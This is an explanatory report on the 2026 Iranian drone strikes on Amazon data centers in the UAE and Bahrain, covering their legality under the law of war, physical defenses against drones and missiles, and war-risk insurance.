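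Unlike a tank, a data center is not military by nature. Moffet and Travers (2026), in *AWS in the Cross-Hairs*, suggest that one inside a military base might qualify as a military target by location. A commercial site's status usually depends on its use, meaning what the building does now, or its purpose, meaning what the enemy intends to do with it. Just Security's July primer, *When Civilian Infrastructure Becomes a Lawful Target*, warns that the mere possibility of future military use is not enough. Almost any data center could run military software in the future, so a looser rule would make nearly all of them targets.

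Klonowska and Schmitt stress that a particular data center must itself serve the military to be a lawful target. A contract between the cloud company and an army is not enough. The Pentagon's use of AWS in Virginia, for example, does not make an AWS building in Dubai a lawful target.

Lawyers disagree about how closely an object's contribution must be connected to the fighting. The American manual does not require the contribution to be direct or proximate, while a study group of the International Law Association requires a "proximate nexus" between the object and the fighting. A data center that stored military intelligence or ran targeting software would meet both standards.

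Backups make the military advantage of an attack harder to judge, because if an army keeps the same data in three places, destroying one may do it no harm. Klonowska and Schmitt think such an attack still offers a definite advantage, but a limited one, which counts for less when the attacker weighs it against civilian harm. The UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) also holds, in *Clouds of war* (2026), that an attacker should assess the advantage without regard to backups.

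That is hard to reconcile with the rule that the advantage can't be hypothetical. If the software restarts elsewhere within seconds and no operation is delayed, the attacker has gained very little. In the UAE, S3 kept working after AWS lost one zone and failed after it lost a second. An army that relied on S3 there would have noticed little disruption until the second strike.

The attacker also has to know what the building does before attacking it. Fars claimed that Iran struck the AWS sites "to identify" their role in enemy operations, but Klonowska and Schmitt say that isn't a lawful reason. Buzatu (2026), in *Bombing Clouds*, makes the same point and adds that verification is harder because cloud companies can move work between sites without outsiders seeing it. The sites are still presumed civilian, so an army can use that presumption to hide real military work.

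The law sets no percentage for how sure an attacker must be that a target is lawful. Klonowska and Schmitt say the required certainty depends on the value of the target, the chance of success, the remaining doubt and the harm to civilians if the attacker is wrong. An attacker therefore needs strong evidence before striking a building full of bank and hospital systems.

### Military and civilian servers in one building

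A data center that serves both civilian and military users is a dual-use object. Suppose it has 1,000 racks of servers, and an air force uses ten of them to plan strikes. Under the prevailing view, the whole building becomes a military objective. The July primer in Just Security favors a minority view that if an attacker can identify and hit only the military part, the rest stays civilian.

The two views would rarely lead to different results for a drone attack, since an explosion, fire and firefighting water can disable every rack in a hall. The difference matters more if the attacker has a precise weapon or can break into the air force's servers over a network. In a building where several companies rent space, such as Batelco's at Askar, ownership also does not determine whether a rack is military, so the attacker would need evidence of what ran on Amazon's racks.

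Each building must be assessed separately, even on a shared campus. The July primer compares the buildings to fuel tanks at a depot, where only the tanks that hold military fuel are targets. Military work in the building Amazon calls DXB62 would not have justified an attack on DXB61 next door.

States also disagree about whether the other 990 racks count as civilian damage. The United States and Israel treat an indivisible building as one military objective and leave its civilian contents out of the proportionality assessment. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) would include them. Klonowska and Schmitt describe both positions without choosing between them. Under either position, the attacker must count harm to people inside the building and damage to neighboring civilian buildings.

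Moffet and Travers argue that an attack on a shared data center may be indiscriminate, because no bomb can single out the military servers. Their reading would protect most commercial data centers even when armies use them. But if the whole building is one military objective, as the prevailing view holds, a drone aimed at it has a specific lawful target, and the civilian losses are judged under the rule of proportionality.

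Data center staff remain civilians even if their building is a military objective. They lose protection only while they take a direct part in hostilities. *In the Line of Fire* (Hickey, Glick and colleagues, 2026) warns that an enemy might argue that engineers who refine AI models for finding targets are doing so. The ICRC's test requires a direct causal link between the act and the harm, and the act must be designed to help one side against the other. A technician who replaces failed disks for all customers should not meet this test.

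### Economic damage and retaliation

Some analysts think Iran mainly wanted to frighten investors and put pressure on governments. Neither aim makes a data center a military objective, because the advantage gained from attacking it has to be military. According to the July primer in Just Security, the prospect of pushing an enemy into negotiations does not count as a military advantage. The primer criticizes the Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission, which ruled on claims from the war between those two countries, for treating effective pressure to end a war as one.

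The US military's law of war manual counts objects that contribute to an enemy's "war-sustaining" capability as lawful targets. The usual example is oil whose export pays for the war. Most states and commentators reject this broader view of economic targets because nearly every business helps pay for a war through taxes, and lost revenue may not mean fewer weapons.

Iran would have to rely on this American doctrine to defend the AWS strikes on economic grounds, and its case would still be weak. Amazon's Gulf data centers do not finance the American military the way oil exports can finance a country's war. The UAE and Bahrain were not attacking Iran in March, so targeting their revenue would be even harder to justify.

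The IRGC presented its April and July attacks on Amazon in Bahrain as retaliation. The law recognizes reprisals, which are otherwise unlawful acts meant to make an enemy stop its own violations. The Protocol forbids reprisals against civilian objects, but Iran is not a party, and the United States disputes that the ban is customary law. Even without the ban, reprisals must meet strict conditions. The July primer lists a demand that the enemy stop, a warning, the failure of other means, proportionality and a decision at a very senior level.

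Reprisals are also lawful only against the state responsible for the violation. For example, the primer says Iran could not answer American violations by attacking a desalination plant in Kuwait. The same reasoning would protect a data center in Bahrain, although Iran could reply that Amazon's data center there is American property.

### Lost payments, health records and the status of data

In assessing proportionality, an attacker must consider some harm that comes after the explosion. Deaths and illnesses count if they occur because the loss of a data center stops critical medical care, but inconvenience does not. Klonowska and Schmitt apply this to Dubai and conclude that trouble accessing a bank account would count only if it led to physical harm, such as severe hunger. Losing a payment app for an hour would not count, but losing it for several weeks might if people could not buy food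 or medicine. Lawyers have not settled whether a system's loss of function counts as harm in itself.

SMEX, a digital-rights group based in Lebanon, gives the example of a hospital that loses its patient records, makes mistakes with medication and misses operations. Moffet and Travers add that data centers may run software for water, electricity and transport. They think an attack might therefore violate the separate ban on destroying things that civilians need to survive, such as water supplies. In the Protocol, however, that ban covers attacks meant to deny civilians those supplies, so the proportionality rule would normally apply to an unintended water failure.

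Only foreseeable harm counts, and outsiders rarely know which services a building supports. But AWS had publicly named the UAE's health ministry and several banks as customers, so an attacker could expect some harm to banking and health services, even without knowing which records were in which building.

It is also unclear whether data is an "object". Destroying a civilian disk is damage to a civilian object. But the Tallinn Manual 2.0, a 2017 study of how international law applies to cyber operations, reports that most of its experts did not consider the data on a disk to be an object, because data is intangible. The ICRC has argued that replacing paper files with digital ones should not reduce their protection.

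Whether data is an object affects how an attacker would assess a loss like the one AWS announced in September. If it is, the expected destruction of the only copy of a company's accounts counts as civilian damage, in addition to the value of the disks. Otherwise, only the physical consequences of losing the accounts count. Proportionality depends on what the attacker could expect beforehand, so the eventual loss does not by itself prove that the attack was disproportionate.

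UNIDIR asks whether military data could itself be a lawful target. If so, an attacker might have a reason to destroy part of the building that holds it, which could harm civilians.

### The test applied to three data centers

A data center in Dubai that runs software for choosing targets in Iran would be a military objective, even if civilians use most of its servers, because it contributes to military action and disabling it would probably slow the attacks on Iran. Iran would still have to take precautions and assess proportionality. If the air force using the software could switch to another site in a minute but a hospital relying on the same data center could not, the small military gain might not justify the expected civilian deaths.

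Training an AI model is a closer case. Ioannis Kalpouzos, a visiting professor at Harvard Law School, told The Intercept (2026) that a data center could be a lawful target while it trains a model that the military is using in its operations, but not merely because it trained the model in the past.

If the same building holds only unclassified military office work, its status depends on how much that work contributes to military action, not on whether it is classified. An unclassified schedule of fuel deliveries to an air base may contribute more than a secret personnel file. Klonowska and Schmitt give the example of personnel records for park rangers employed by the US Army Corps of Engineers, which make no effective contribution. Soldiers' leave requests and routine email probably do not either, because losing them would hardly affect the fighting.

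Military payroll is harder to classify. The Bank Sepah data center in Tehran, struck in March, held salary data for Iran's armed forces. If payroll alone does not justify attacking a data center in Dubai, the same is true in Tehran. Moffet and Travers found too little information to judge the American and Israeli strikes on Iranian data centers.

A building that serves only banks and hospitals is a civilian object. Nobody may attack it, even when it is empty, so the question of weighing military advantage against harm does not arise. If a drone aimed at a nearby military target damages the building by accident, the attacker has to show that the expected damage was not excessive and that it took precautions. This could apply to the Bahrain strike of 2 March, which landed near the AWS site, if Iran was aiming at a military target.

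Small changes in the facts can change these answers:

| Change in the facts | Effect |
|---|---|
| The air force moved its targeting software abroad last week | The building is civilian again, unless reliable evidence shows that the software will return |
| The software runs in a separate building on the same campus | Only that building is a military objective |
| The air force will start using the building next month | It may already be a military objective, if the evidence is reliable |
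| The attacker knows only that the air force is an AWS customer | The attacker must presume that the building is civilian |
| The military office system begins to schedule ammunition deliveries | The building probably becomes a military objective |
| A hospital keeps its only patient records beside the targeting software | The building is still a military objective, but an attack is harder to justify |

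### Whether Iran could use force in the UAE and Bahrain

The right to use force in another country comes from a different body of law, based on the UN Charter. Article 51 of the Charter allows a state to defend itself against an armed attack, but that state must still obey the targeting rules, which bind aggressor and victim equally. A good self-defense argument would therefore not have made the AWS sites lawful targets.

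To claim self-defense, Iran first had to show that it was the victim of an unlawful attack. Schmitt had argued before the war that an American strike would violate the ban on the use of force, according to the Strauss Center's *Iran Strikes* (2026). McBrien's *U.S. Submits Article 51 Letter on 'Operation Epic Fury' to UNSC* (2026) reports that the United States told the Security Council on 10 March that it was defending itself and Israel. If that claim were correct, Iran would have had no right of self-defense against the offensive.

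Iran also had to justify striking countries that denied letting the United States attack from their soil. Its UN ambassador, Amir Saeid Iravani, relied on the UN General Assembly's 1974 definition of aggression, according to Eghtesad Online (2026). Under Article 3(f), a state commits aggression if it allows another state to use its territory for an act of aggression. Iravani accused the Gulf states of letting American forces attack from their bases and said Iran had struck only the "bases and facilities of aggressors".

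The six Gulf monarchies condemned the attacks on their territory and civilian infrastructure in a joint letter to the UN in early March, according to Rudaw's *Iran responds to Gulf states letter to UN, calls for accountability*. The Al Jazeera opinion article *Iran's legal case for striking the Gulf collapses under scrutiny* argues that hosting a foreign base is not aggression, and that the definition of aggression leaves the Security Council to decide what qualifies.

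Hosting a base is different from allowing attacks from it, so a great deal depends on where American aircraft and missiles came from. In *Gulf States and Iran* (Opinio Juris, 2026), Chiara Redaelli and Antonio Bultrini conclude that Iran would have a strong argument for striking bases from which the United States launched attacks.

That argument does not extend easily to a commercial data center. Opinio Juris' *The Best Available Self-Defense* (2026) distinguishes American bases in the Gulf from civilian sites such as a hotel in Dubai and the Habshan gas complex in Abu Dhabi, and calls Iran's strikes on the civilian sites "indefensible". It cites the *Oil Platforms* case, which Iran brought after the United States destroyed some of its platforms. In that case, the International Court of Justice required a state claiming self-defense to show how its target was connected to the attack against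 it. By the same standard, Iran would have to show how the AWS buildings were connected to the attacks on Iran, and American ownership would not be enough.

Iran also struck American bases, for which it had a stronger legal case. *Attacking Foreign Bases in Self-Defence* (Anthony, 2026) reports that these strikes caused an estimated $800 million in damage within weeks.

The Gulf states' right of self-defense also allowed them to ask other countries for help. Middle East Eye reports that Britain said on 1 March that it was acting in defense of Gulf states that had requested support.

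ACLED reported that Bahrain attacked Iran in early July, which may have strengthened Iran's argument about Bahrain. Bahrain could answer that it was defending itself against months of Iranian strikes. In either case, Iran needed evidence that the data centers it hit were military objectives.

### What lawyers concluded about the strikes

Moffet and Travers reached the harshest conclusion, calling the AWS attacks "likely war crimes". They found no indication that the UAE and Bahrain sites supported military AI or would in future. Vincent Boulanin, a military technology researcher, told Euronews (2026) that the infrastructure was very likely purely civilian and the attack therefore unlawful.

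Klonowska and Schmitt, more cautiously, wrote that the strikes were unlawful if the sites had no current or almost certain future military use, but that the public record was not enough to determine whether they did. They thought an army using the sites would be more likely to run AI there than to store data, because nearby servers respond faster. Buzatu and UNIDIR likewise found no public proof of military work at the sites. León Castellanos-Jankiewicz, of the Asser Institute in The Hague, told The Intercept that legality depends on what the specific facility is being used for at the time.

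Iran made a more specific claim than the one from Fars. According to Hickey and colleagues, Iran said the US military had used the sites for intelligence analysis and war simulations. If that was true and Iran had good evidence for it before the strikes, the sites could have been military objectives. Iran has published no such evidence.

Based on what is publicly known, the direct strikes in the UAE were probably unlawful. Because the data centers were presumed civilian, Iran needed evidence that they were military targets, and its own media suggested that it was still looking for some. To establish a war crime, a prosecutor would also have to prove that the people responsible intended to attack a civilian object. A commander who carelessly believed a false report may have broken the targeting rules without committing that crime.

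Boulanin thought the UAE could bring a legal case, but it would have difficulty finding a court. Iran, the UAE and Bahrain have not joined the International Criminal Court, and the International Court of Justice can hear a dispute only if both states have accepted its authority.

### Proposals to separate military and civilian computing

States must take feasible steps to protect civilians under their control from enemy attacks. Klonowska and Schmitt suggest that armies stay out of data centers that serve civilians, put military systems in separate buildings or portable units, or at least avoid sharing a building with hospitals and banks. South Korea, for example, has a dedicated military data center, so a North Korean attack on it in 2017 did not affect civilian services.

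Moffet and Travers consider physical separation a duty and compare a shared data center to a munitions factory in a residential area. But the Protocol requires such precautions only "to the maximum extent feasible", and armies can argue that separation is impractical. Israel, for instance, says commercial providers offer chips and storage that its own data centers cannot match. Hickey and colleagues, lawyers at Mayer Brown who advise companies, say a provider may be unable to separate a government customer's work if the customer buys an ordinary commercial service.

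Many cloud companies separate customers by software, which stops customers from reading one another's data but leaves the data in the same building. Hickey and colleagues suggest labeling military work so that the company can track it or send it elsewhere. The labels would not help an attacker tell which buildings held military work unless the company published them, and publishing them would reveal where the military targets were.

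Separating military from civilian data centers also shifts some of the danger to people living near the military sites, because a data center that works only for the military is easier to identify and attack lawfully. Hospitals that store their records elsewhere would still have them if a military site were struck.

Other proposals would make civilian sites easier to recognize. Hickey and colleagues advise companies to tell governments and potential enemies what their data centers do and whom an attack would harm. The ICRC is developing a digital emblem, a machine-readable version of the red cross that would mark the computer systems of hospitals and aid organizations. Its developers announced a prototype in July 2026. The emblem is meant for cyber operations, though, and does not solve the problem of hospitals and armies using the same data center.

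SMEX wants military and civilian uses kept separate and argues that data centers should not be lawful targets. That would change the law, since a data center that runs targeting software can be a lawful target now. Inverarity (2026), in *The world's internet infrastructure is under threat*, calls for an international legal framework to protect data centers and undersea cables. Buzatu proposes a less formal agreement modeled on the Montreux Document, a 2008 statement of how existing law applies to private military companies. Governments, cloud providers and civil society would agree on how to apply the law to military AI in commercial data centers and how to audit those centers.

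Audits might have mattered more in March than separating military from civilian work, since the AWS sites may have hosted no military work. An independent auditor could confirm, without naming customers, that a building hosts only civilian work, but this would protect the building only if the enemy trusted the auditor and was willing to obey the law.

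## Protecting data centers against drones and missiles

After March 2026, Gulf governments and the companies building there also considered physical defenses, because the law protects a data center only if the attacker obeys it. In the first eleven days of the war, the UAE's air defenses stopped about 94% of the Iranian drones they detected, but drones still hit two AWS data centers. By December 2026 the UAE was considering putting data centers underground, though no published report describes one being built.

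### Why data centers are hard to defend

A large data center stays in one place for decades, and anyone with satellite images can find it. The IRGC's April video showed the site of Stargate UAE, although its location was not public knowledge. Two people later confirmed to Reuters that the site was near Al Dhafra Air Base, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). The campus around it was to cover 26 square kilometers.

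Much of the essential equipment also has to be outdoors or open to the air. Servers turn nearly all their electricity into heat, so a 200-megawatt data center needs chillers or cooling towers that can release about 200 megawatts of heat. Generators need air and an exhaust, and transformers usually stand in a yard beside the building. A drone can therefore shut down a server hall by damaging the power or cooling equipment outside it. At Askar in July, Iran hit the substation as well as the data center.

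In *Data centers are caught in the crossfire of the Iran war* (Jones, 2026), John Bekisz of the security consultancy Guidepost says that missile attack "has not been the top priority". Data center operators worried more about car bombs and smuggled explosives, and installed vehicle barriers, blast-proof windows and doors that resist forced entry. Some have added drones and wheeled robots to patrol the grounds.

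### National air defense

The UAE buys its air defenses from several countries. Fainberg and Fadlon, in *The UAE's First Sustained Air Defense Stress Test*, an April study from Tel Aviv University, list the main systems:

| Layer | Systems | Approximate altitude | Main targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| High altitude | THAAD (US) | 40–150 km | Medium-range ballistic missiles |
| Upper atmosphere | Patriot PAC-3 (US) | 20–40 km or more | Shorter-range ballistic missiles, cruise missiles, aircraft |
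| Medium range | Cheongung (South Korea); Barak-8 and Spyder (Israel) | 10–25 km | Aircraft, cruise missiles, drones |
| Point defense | Pantsir-S1 (Russia) | Below 10–15 km | Drones, rockets, mortar rounds |
| Very short range | SkyKnight (UAE) | Below 10 km | Small drones |

TRENDS Research, an Abu Dhabi think tank, describes these layers as a series of second chances, in which Patriot fires if THAAD misses, and so on down to SkyKnight. This fits a ballistic missile, which falls through every altitude. A Shahed stays too low for THAAD to intercept, so the defenders have fewer chances to stop it. Fighter jets and Apache helicopters also hunted drones over the UAE.

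Drones are also hard to detect. In Breaking Defense's *UAE fights off outsized share of Iranian attacks* (2026), Jean Loup Samaan of the National University of Singapore explained that drones fly low and change course easily. He said most Gulf systems were built to stop missiles and rockets. Andreas Krieg of King's College London added that Iran had hit early-warning radars at the start of the war, and that the defenders seemed to be saving their interceptors for ballistic missiles. In March, Ukraine sent 201 military advisers to the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Qatar to help defend against drones.

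### The UAE's interception figures

For the first eleven days, the UAE's Ministry of Defence published both how many drones it had detected and how many it had stopped. *Iran conflict 2026* (Binnie, 2026) gives the count for the first day, and *Ministry of Defence* (Al Jundi) gives the total to 2 March. The later totals are from Breaking Defense and Aletihad's *UAE air defences intercept 8 ballistic missiles, 26 UAVs* (2026).

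| Period | Drones detected | Intercepted | Not intercepted | Share intercepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 February | 209 | 195 | 14 | 93% |
| 28 February–2 March | 689 | 645 | 44 | 94% |
| 28 February–8 March | 1,422 | 1,342 | 80 | 94% |
| 28 February–10 March | 1,475 | 1,385 | 90 | 94% |

On 1 and 2 March, when AWS lost its two UAE zones, the ministry detected 480 drones and intercepted 450 (the second row minus the first). The two that hit Amazon's buildings were presumably among the other 30, unless the radars missed them.

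The interception rate also varied from day to day. On 10 March, the defenders stopped only 26 of 35 drones, or 74%. They did much better against ballistic missiles. Of the 262 detected by then, they destroyed 241, while 19 fell into the sea and two struck the UAE.

The ministry then stopped publishing detections and gave only the number of weapons it had "engaged". Brian Carter of the American Enterprise Institute thought the ministry wanted to hide how many interceptors it had used. By 10 May the total had reached 551 ballistic missiles, 29 cruise missiles and 2,265 drones, according to Emirates247's *UAE air defences intercept two UAVs* (2026).

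Those totals alone are not enough to calculate a success rate. "Engaged" may include drones that the defenders shot at and missed. Even if they intercepted every drone they engaged, 2,265 would be 94% of about 2,410 drones but only 75% of 3,020.

Some published interception rates are higher than the ministry's own numbers support. TRENDS Research gives an overall rate of 96%, but its figures, 927 interceptions out of 998 missiles and drones, come to 93%. Fainberg and Fadlon put the rate above 95% for both ballistic missiles and drones throughout the period to the April ceasefire, but warn that wartime censorship made this hard to verify. The ministry's drone totals to 10 March give a rate slightly below 95%.

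Saudi Arabia has reported a similar result against the Houthis. It made 252 interceptions in 278 attacks over five months, or 91%, according to an intelligence assessment described in *Saudi Arabia shoots down 90 per cent of Houthi missiles* (Harding, 2026).

Falling wreckage can cause damage even after a successful interception. Al Jundi reported that the UAE had destroyed all eight cruise missiles detected by 2 March, but that they still caused "some collateral damage".

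### What a 95% interception rate means for one site

Suppose an attacker launches 20 drones at a data center, and the defenders have a 95% chance of stopping each one. On average, one gets through (20 × 0.05). If the outcomes are independent, the chance of stopping all 20 is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, so the chance that at least one gets through is about 64%.

| Chance of stopping each drone | Average number that get through | Chance that at least one gets through |
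|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.2 | 18% |
| 97% | 0.6 | 46% |
| 95% | 1.0 | 64% |
| 94% (the UAE's rate to 10 March) | 1.2 | 71% |
| 74% (the UAE's rate on 10 March alone) | 5.2 | Over 99% |

A national interception rate of 94% can thus be a good result for a country and still leave a single site in danger. A last layer of defense close to the building would reduce that danger. In the table, if a local system stops half of the drones that get past national defenses, the combined rate rises to 97% and the chance of a hit falls from 71% to 46%.

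In a real attack, the outcomes would not be independent, because several drones may get through together if a radar fails or a battery runs out of missiles. In the extreme case, the defenders stop all 20 drones 95% of the time and none the other 5%. The average is still one hit, but the chance of any hit is only 5%, and when it happens the site takes 20 hits. The true rate for a particular data center also depends on how well the country protects that area, which the ministry has not published.

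### The cost of interceptors and drones

A Patriot interceptor costs millions of dollars, while common estimates for a Shahed drone are in the tens of thousands, so the interceptor can cost about a hundred times as much as the drone it stops. In a comparison quoted by Axios, a $5,000 drone destroys a $20 billion data center, but that price is very low for a Shahed, and one drone is unlikely to destroy a site of that size. It could, however, disable part of the site for months.

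The value of firing an interceptor depends on the damage it prevents, which a comparison of missile and drone prices leaves out. Suppose a $3 million interceptor has a 90% chance of stopping a drone that would otherwise do $100 million of damage. Firing it prevents $90 million of damage on average, so it is worth the $3 million even if the drone was cheap.

The number of interceptors is the harder limit. Fainberg and Fadlon list UAE orders for 60 PAC-3 missiles in 2017 and 452 in 2019, in addition to an earlier purchase. Those two orders total 512 missiles, fewer than the 551 ballistic missiles the UAE had engaged by May, and defenders often fire two interceptors at one target. THAAD and the South Korean system also engaged ballistic missiles, but the UAE clearly did not have enough Patriot interceptors to use them on 2,265 drones as well.

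Fainberg and Fadlon think Iran used cheap drones mainly to drain these stocks. In March the United States approved an $8.46 billion emergency package for the UAE that included THAAD equipment, anti-drone systems and missiles for fighter jets. Because the package also covers defense against ballistic missiles, its price can't be used to work out the cost of stopping a drone.

### Short-range anti-drone systems

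Guns and small missiles placed near a site are cheaper to fire than a Patriot and better suited to slow, low-flying targets. SkyKnight, for example, has a range of up to 10 km and can launch up to five missiles per second, according to TRENDS Research. These systems are unlikely to stop a ballistic missile because it arrives too fast.

An air-defense battery with a range of 10 km can cover one campus but not a whole cloud region, because AWS's availability zones are many kilometers apart. Each zone may need its own battery.

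Defenders can also use electronic jamming to cut a drone's radio link or confuse its satellite navigation without using up a missile. A drone that steers by its own instruments can keep flying, though less accurately, and could still hit a target as large as a data center. Jamming can also interfere with nearby aircraft and phones, a serious drawback near Dubai or Abu Dhabi airport.

### Blast walls, screens and reinforced buildings

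Concrete or earth walls protect equipment from the fragments and blast of a nearby explosion, but not from a drone that hits the roof. Such walls could have reduced the damage to the Bahrain data center in March, which RUSI attributed to debris from a nearby strike.

Netting or a steel cage over a transformer can make a small drone explode before it reaches the equipment. Ukraine has built such barriers around its substations. A heavy missile would break through them. Screens around chillers or generators must also allow enough airflow, or the equipment will overheat.

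Blast-resistant concrete, which the UAE is considering for its AI campus, can keep a drone's explosion out of the server hall. It is easier to include in a new building than to add to an existing one, because the existing columns and foundations may not support a much heavier roof. Murat Kantarcioglu, a computer scientist at Virginia Tech, told Jones that adding protection to existing data centers would take significant time and effort.

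### Underground data centers

An underground hall offers the best protection for servers. Rock and soil absorb the blast from drones and many missiles, though bunker-penetrating weapons can reach shallow halls. Companies in the United States, China and Europe have put data centers in old mines, caves and Cold War bunkers.

Jones obtained cost estimates from Larry Hall, who owns a bunker business in Kansas and so has an interest in promoting them:

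| | Above ground | Underground |
|---|---|---|
| Construction cost in the US | About half the underground cost | More than $2,000 per square foot |
| Construction time | 1.5 to 3 years | More than 3 years |

Jones estimates that a concrete shelter for an average data center, about the size of a Manhattan city block, might cost $200 million before power, cooling and servers. At $2,000 per square foot, that would cover 100,000 square feet, so a shelter for a larger AI data center would cost more. The cheapest bunker Hall had priced was an existing one that cost $45 million for 54,000 square feet, or about $830 per square foot. Prices in the Gulf could be higher, depending on ground conditions.

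Even several hundred million dollars is a small part of the $30 billion budget for Stargate UAE. Delay may matter more to an AI company, because expensive chips lose value quickly as newer ones appear. Maintenance and expansion are also harder underground.

The main technical weakness of an underground data center is that only the servers are fully protected. Heat still has to reach the surface, electricity and fiber have to come in, and generators need air. An attacker who destroys the cooling towers can force the operator to shut down an intact hall. The data would probably survive, which is an advantage over what happened in mec1-az2, but customers would still lose the service.

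The UAE is mostly flat desert, with mountains in Ras Al Khaimah and Fujairah in the north and northeast. Officials are considering mountain sites for the most sensitive data, including the military's, according to The Straits Times. Fujairah also has the advantage of being where most of the country's undersea cables land. Moving military data out of commercial data centers could also give an enemy less reason to attack those centers. Zachary Kallenborn of King's College London told Kahn that data centers would become more frequent targets if they turned into hubs for military information.

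### Spare equipment and distant sites

Extra generators would not have kept mec1-az2 running on 1 March, because firefighters shut down the generators along with the grid supply. Extra generators help more if the operator divides the building into sections with separate power supplies and fire barriers, so that the fire department can cut power to one section and leave the others on. Spare transformers and chillers, stored off site, would shorten repairs that otherwise have to wait months for replacements to be made.

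Spreading computing over distant sites limits how much an attacker can destroy at once. Suppose the same 20 drones, each with a 5% chance of getting through, attack ten small sites instead of one campus, two at each. Each site has almost a 10% chance of being hit, so on average about one site is still hit, but it holds only a tenth of the computing. The benefit is greatest where the campus would have relied on one substation or cooling plant. However, ten sites need ten power connections and ten sets of short-range defenses, or some sites will have no such defenses.

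AI companies cannot divide all their work this way. Computers in different cities can easily answer different users' questions, but training a large model is harder to split because thousands of chips have to exchange results constantly, and slow links between sites leave them waiting.

The Saudi AI company Humain already holds over 200 pieces of land around the kingdom and plans to connect its sites by several fiber routes, its chief executive, Tareq Amin, said, according to DIGITIMES. Because the plots are all in one country, they protect better against the loss of a building than against a long war. Semafor's *The risk-off sentiment in Gulf data centers may be overblown* (2026) reported that investors and analysts expected businesses to spread more of their data to Europe and thought the UAE might have to look abroad for sites. Kantarcioglu considers copies in another region the cheapest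 protection for ordinary data.

### Who should defend a private data center

The analyst Jesse Marks argues that Gulf states should defend data centers as they already defend oil refineries and desalination plants. In his view, cited by Jones, data centers are no more vulnerable to ballistic missiles than refineries are. Their protection depends on whether governments include them in air-defense plans or treat them as ordinary commercial property. Inclusion would not guarantee their safety, however. Energy facilities suffered nearly half of the attacks on non-military sites that ACLED counted in the Gulf monarchies. Air-defense batteries assigned to data centers would also be unavailable to protect water plants, whose loss could endanger far more people.

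The state is still the only realistic operator of the larger weapons. Interceptors depend on national radars and on officers who can tell a drone from an airliner, and a company can't provide these alone. The United States normally sells Patriot and THAAD to governments, and has to approve any transfer to someone else. Private use of even small anti-drone weapons is often illegal. American federal law, for example, treats shooting down a drone as destroying an aircraft, and generally bars companies from using jammers. A Gulf government would also have political reasons to refuse to let a company use such weapons, since a foreign company's mistake over a busy airport could kill hundreds of people or start a conflict with a neighbor.

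Company guards who fire at Iranian drones could lose their legal protection. In the ICRC's view, guards take part in hostilities if they defend a military objective against enemy forces, but not if they defend people against an unlawful attack. An interceptor operator near Al Dhafra would have seconds to decide and might not know whether a drone was heading for the data center or the air base.

Companies can more easily pay for walls, spare equipment and copies of data, and share information with the armed forces. In July, the head of a defense technology company advised commercial businesses to coordinate with the military for protection, according to The New York Sun's *Tech Companies Increasingly Targeted as Satellite Images Back Up Latest Claims*. Bekisz expects governments to set minimum security standards for data centers and audit them.

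Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, controls G42, the company leading the Stargate UAE project. Amazon has no comparable connection to the Emirati government, so it may find it harder to get an air defense battery placed near its buildings.

The United States supplies many of the weapons and has troops in both countries, but those troops have their own bases to protect. When interceptors ran short in Bahrain, US forces reportedly protected their bases first. If American soldiers guarded American data centers, Iran could also more easily present the sites as part of the US war effort.

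### Whether military protection changes a site's civilian status

An army's defense of a civilian data center does not make the center a military objective, but the air-defense battery is one, and an enemy may attack it if the expected harm to civilians is not excessive. Putting a launcher on the roof could make the building itself a lawful target, because the army would be using it as a firing position. A launcher several kilometers away can protect the building without exposing it to an attack aimed at the launcher.

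Additional Protocol I protects purely defensive weapons from attack at dams, dykes and nuclear power stations, but this exception does not cover data centers. Walls, nets and underground halls do not raise the same legal problems because they are not weapons.

### What had been decided and built by December 2026

Emirati officials began reviewing their AI plans soon after the first Iranian attacks. Reuters, citing six unnamed people, reported on 11 September that the five-gigawatt campus would now probably become a network of data centers across the country. G42 replied that work was "progressing as planned" and that it continuously reviewed the project's details for security and resilience.

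Two months later, the plans were still under evaluation, according to il Giornale's *Strutture sotterranee, l'idea degli Emirati per proteggere la propria economia* (2026). Yasir Iqbal, an analyst quoted in the article, expects the Gulf's next construction boom to be underground. The article adds that crowded Gulf cities had begun moving infrastructure underground before the war to save space.

| Measure | Known status |
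|---|---|
| Underground or mountain data centers in the UAE | Under consideration; no reported construction |
| Splitting up the five-gigawatt campus | Likely, according to unnamed sources; no published plan |
| Interceptors and jammers for the campus | In the revised design, according to unnamed sources; no reported installation |
| Blast-resistant concrete, spare power and cooling | Likely additions, according to one unnamed source |
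| First phase of Stargate UAE | Under construction, with some changes expected against air attack |
| Humain's sites in Saudi Arabia | The company says it has secured the land |
| Underground fuel tanks at Dubai's Al Maktoum airport | The airport operator's stated intention |

Reuters could not establish how close the UAE was to a final plan or what the changes would cost. Daniel Benaim, a former American diplomat responsible for the region, called such changes "vitally necessary" and expected every Gulf country to look for ways to reduce the risk. The first phase of Stargate UAE will be harder to change than later phases because construction began in 2025, before the war.

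## Insurance, contracts and who pays for war damage

After the March strikes, Amazon recorded a charge for its damaged data centers and waived at least a month of customers' bills. Customers probably bore most of their own losses from the outage and the missing data. Ordinary insurance excludes war. Developers could buy separate war cover in the Gulf, but by April its price had risen twentyfold and the maximum cover for one data center had fallen from $3 billion to about $100 million.

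### What ordinary policies exclude

A company normally insures a data center with a property policy, which pays for repairs, and business-interruption cover, which replaces the income lost in the meantime. Standard property policies typically exclude war and terrorism, according to *Physical damage and business interruption*, a guide from the insurance broker Lockton. The war exclusion usually extends to undeclared wars and to damage that war causes indirectly. A property policy would normally pay for fire and water damage after an electrical fault, but at mec1-az2 the insurer could trace both back to the drone and apply the exclusion.

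Owners who want protection against war have to buy it separately. The table combines Lockton's descriptions with the usual effect of each policy.

| Policy | What it covers | An Iranian drone strike |
|---|---|---|
| Property and business interruption | Fire, flood and accidents, and income lost during repairs | Normally excluded |
| Sabotage and terrorism | Attacks with a political, ideological or religious motive | Doubtful, since the insurer may call it war |
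| War risk | War, insurrection and major military conflict | Covered if the wording includes undeclared wars |
| Political violence | Several levels, from riots up to war | Covered if the buyer chose a level that includes war |
| Non-damage business interruption | Income lost without damage to the owner's property | May cover an evacuation or a closed road |
| Contingent business interruption | Income lost because a supplier or customer has stopped work | Often subject to the same war exclusion as the property policy |

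Lockton's guide says in one place that war-risk policies are usually limited to "declared or traditional forms of conflict", and in another that they also cover undeclared wars. A data center owner whose policy followed the narrower description could have bought war cover and still faced a dispute over whether it included drone damage.

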